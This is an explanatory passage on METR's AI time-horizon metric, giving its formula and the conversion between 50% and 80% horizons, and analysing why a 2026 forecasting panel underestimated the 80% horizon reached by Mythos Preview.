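The clearest test of whether people underestimated AI comes from METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which equals h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

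In April and May 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the best 80% horizon by the end of the year would be about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 18 minutes short of that forecast with almost eight months left. METR had tested an early version, so the April version may have been better.

Part of the error came from cautious extrapolation. The best public models at the time had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If we assume it was 1.1 hours in early February, when Opus 4.6 was released, then doubling every six and a half months, the longer-run rate, brings it to 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the panel's forecast. Doubling every four months, the more recent rate, brings it to 3.4 hours in August and about 7 hours by the end of the year.

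Mythos Preview accounts for the rest of the panel's eight-month error. Starting from the model's 3.1 hours at its announcement, the faster recent trend reaches 3.4 hours in late April, about four months earlier than it would have without the model. So a forecaster who had used that trend would have avoided roughly half of the error without knowing anything about unreleased models.

The other half was also partly public. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and published many of its scores on 7 April, so most or all of the panel could have known about it. They did not have its time horizon until 8 May, and it was hard to guess from the other scores. In April, one outsider converted the model's result on SWE-bench Verified into an 80% time horizon of 11 hours. Another used its gain on SWE-bench Pro to estimate 2.5 to 4 hours, a range that included METR's later result.
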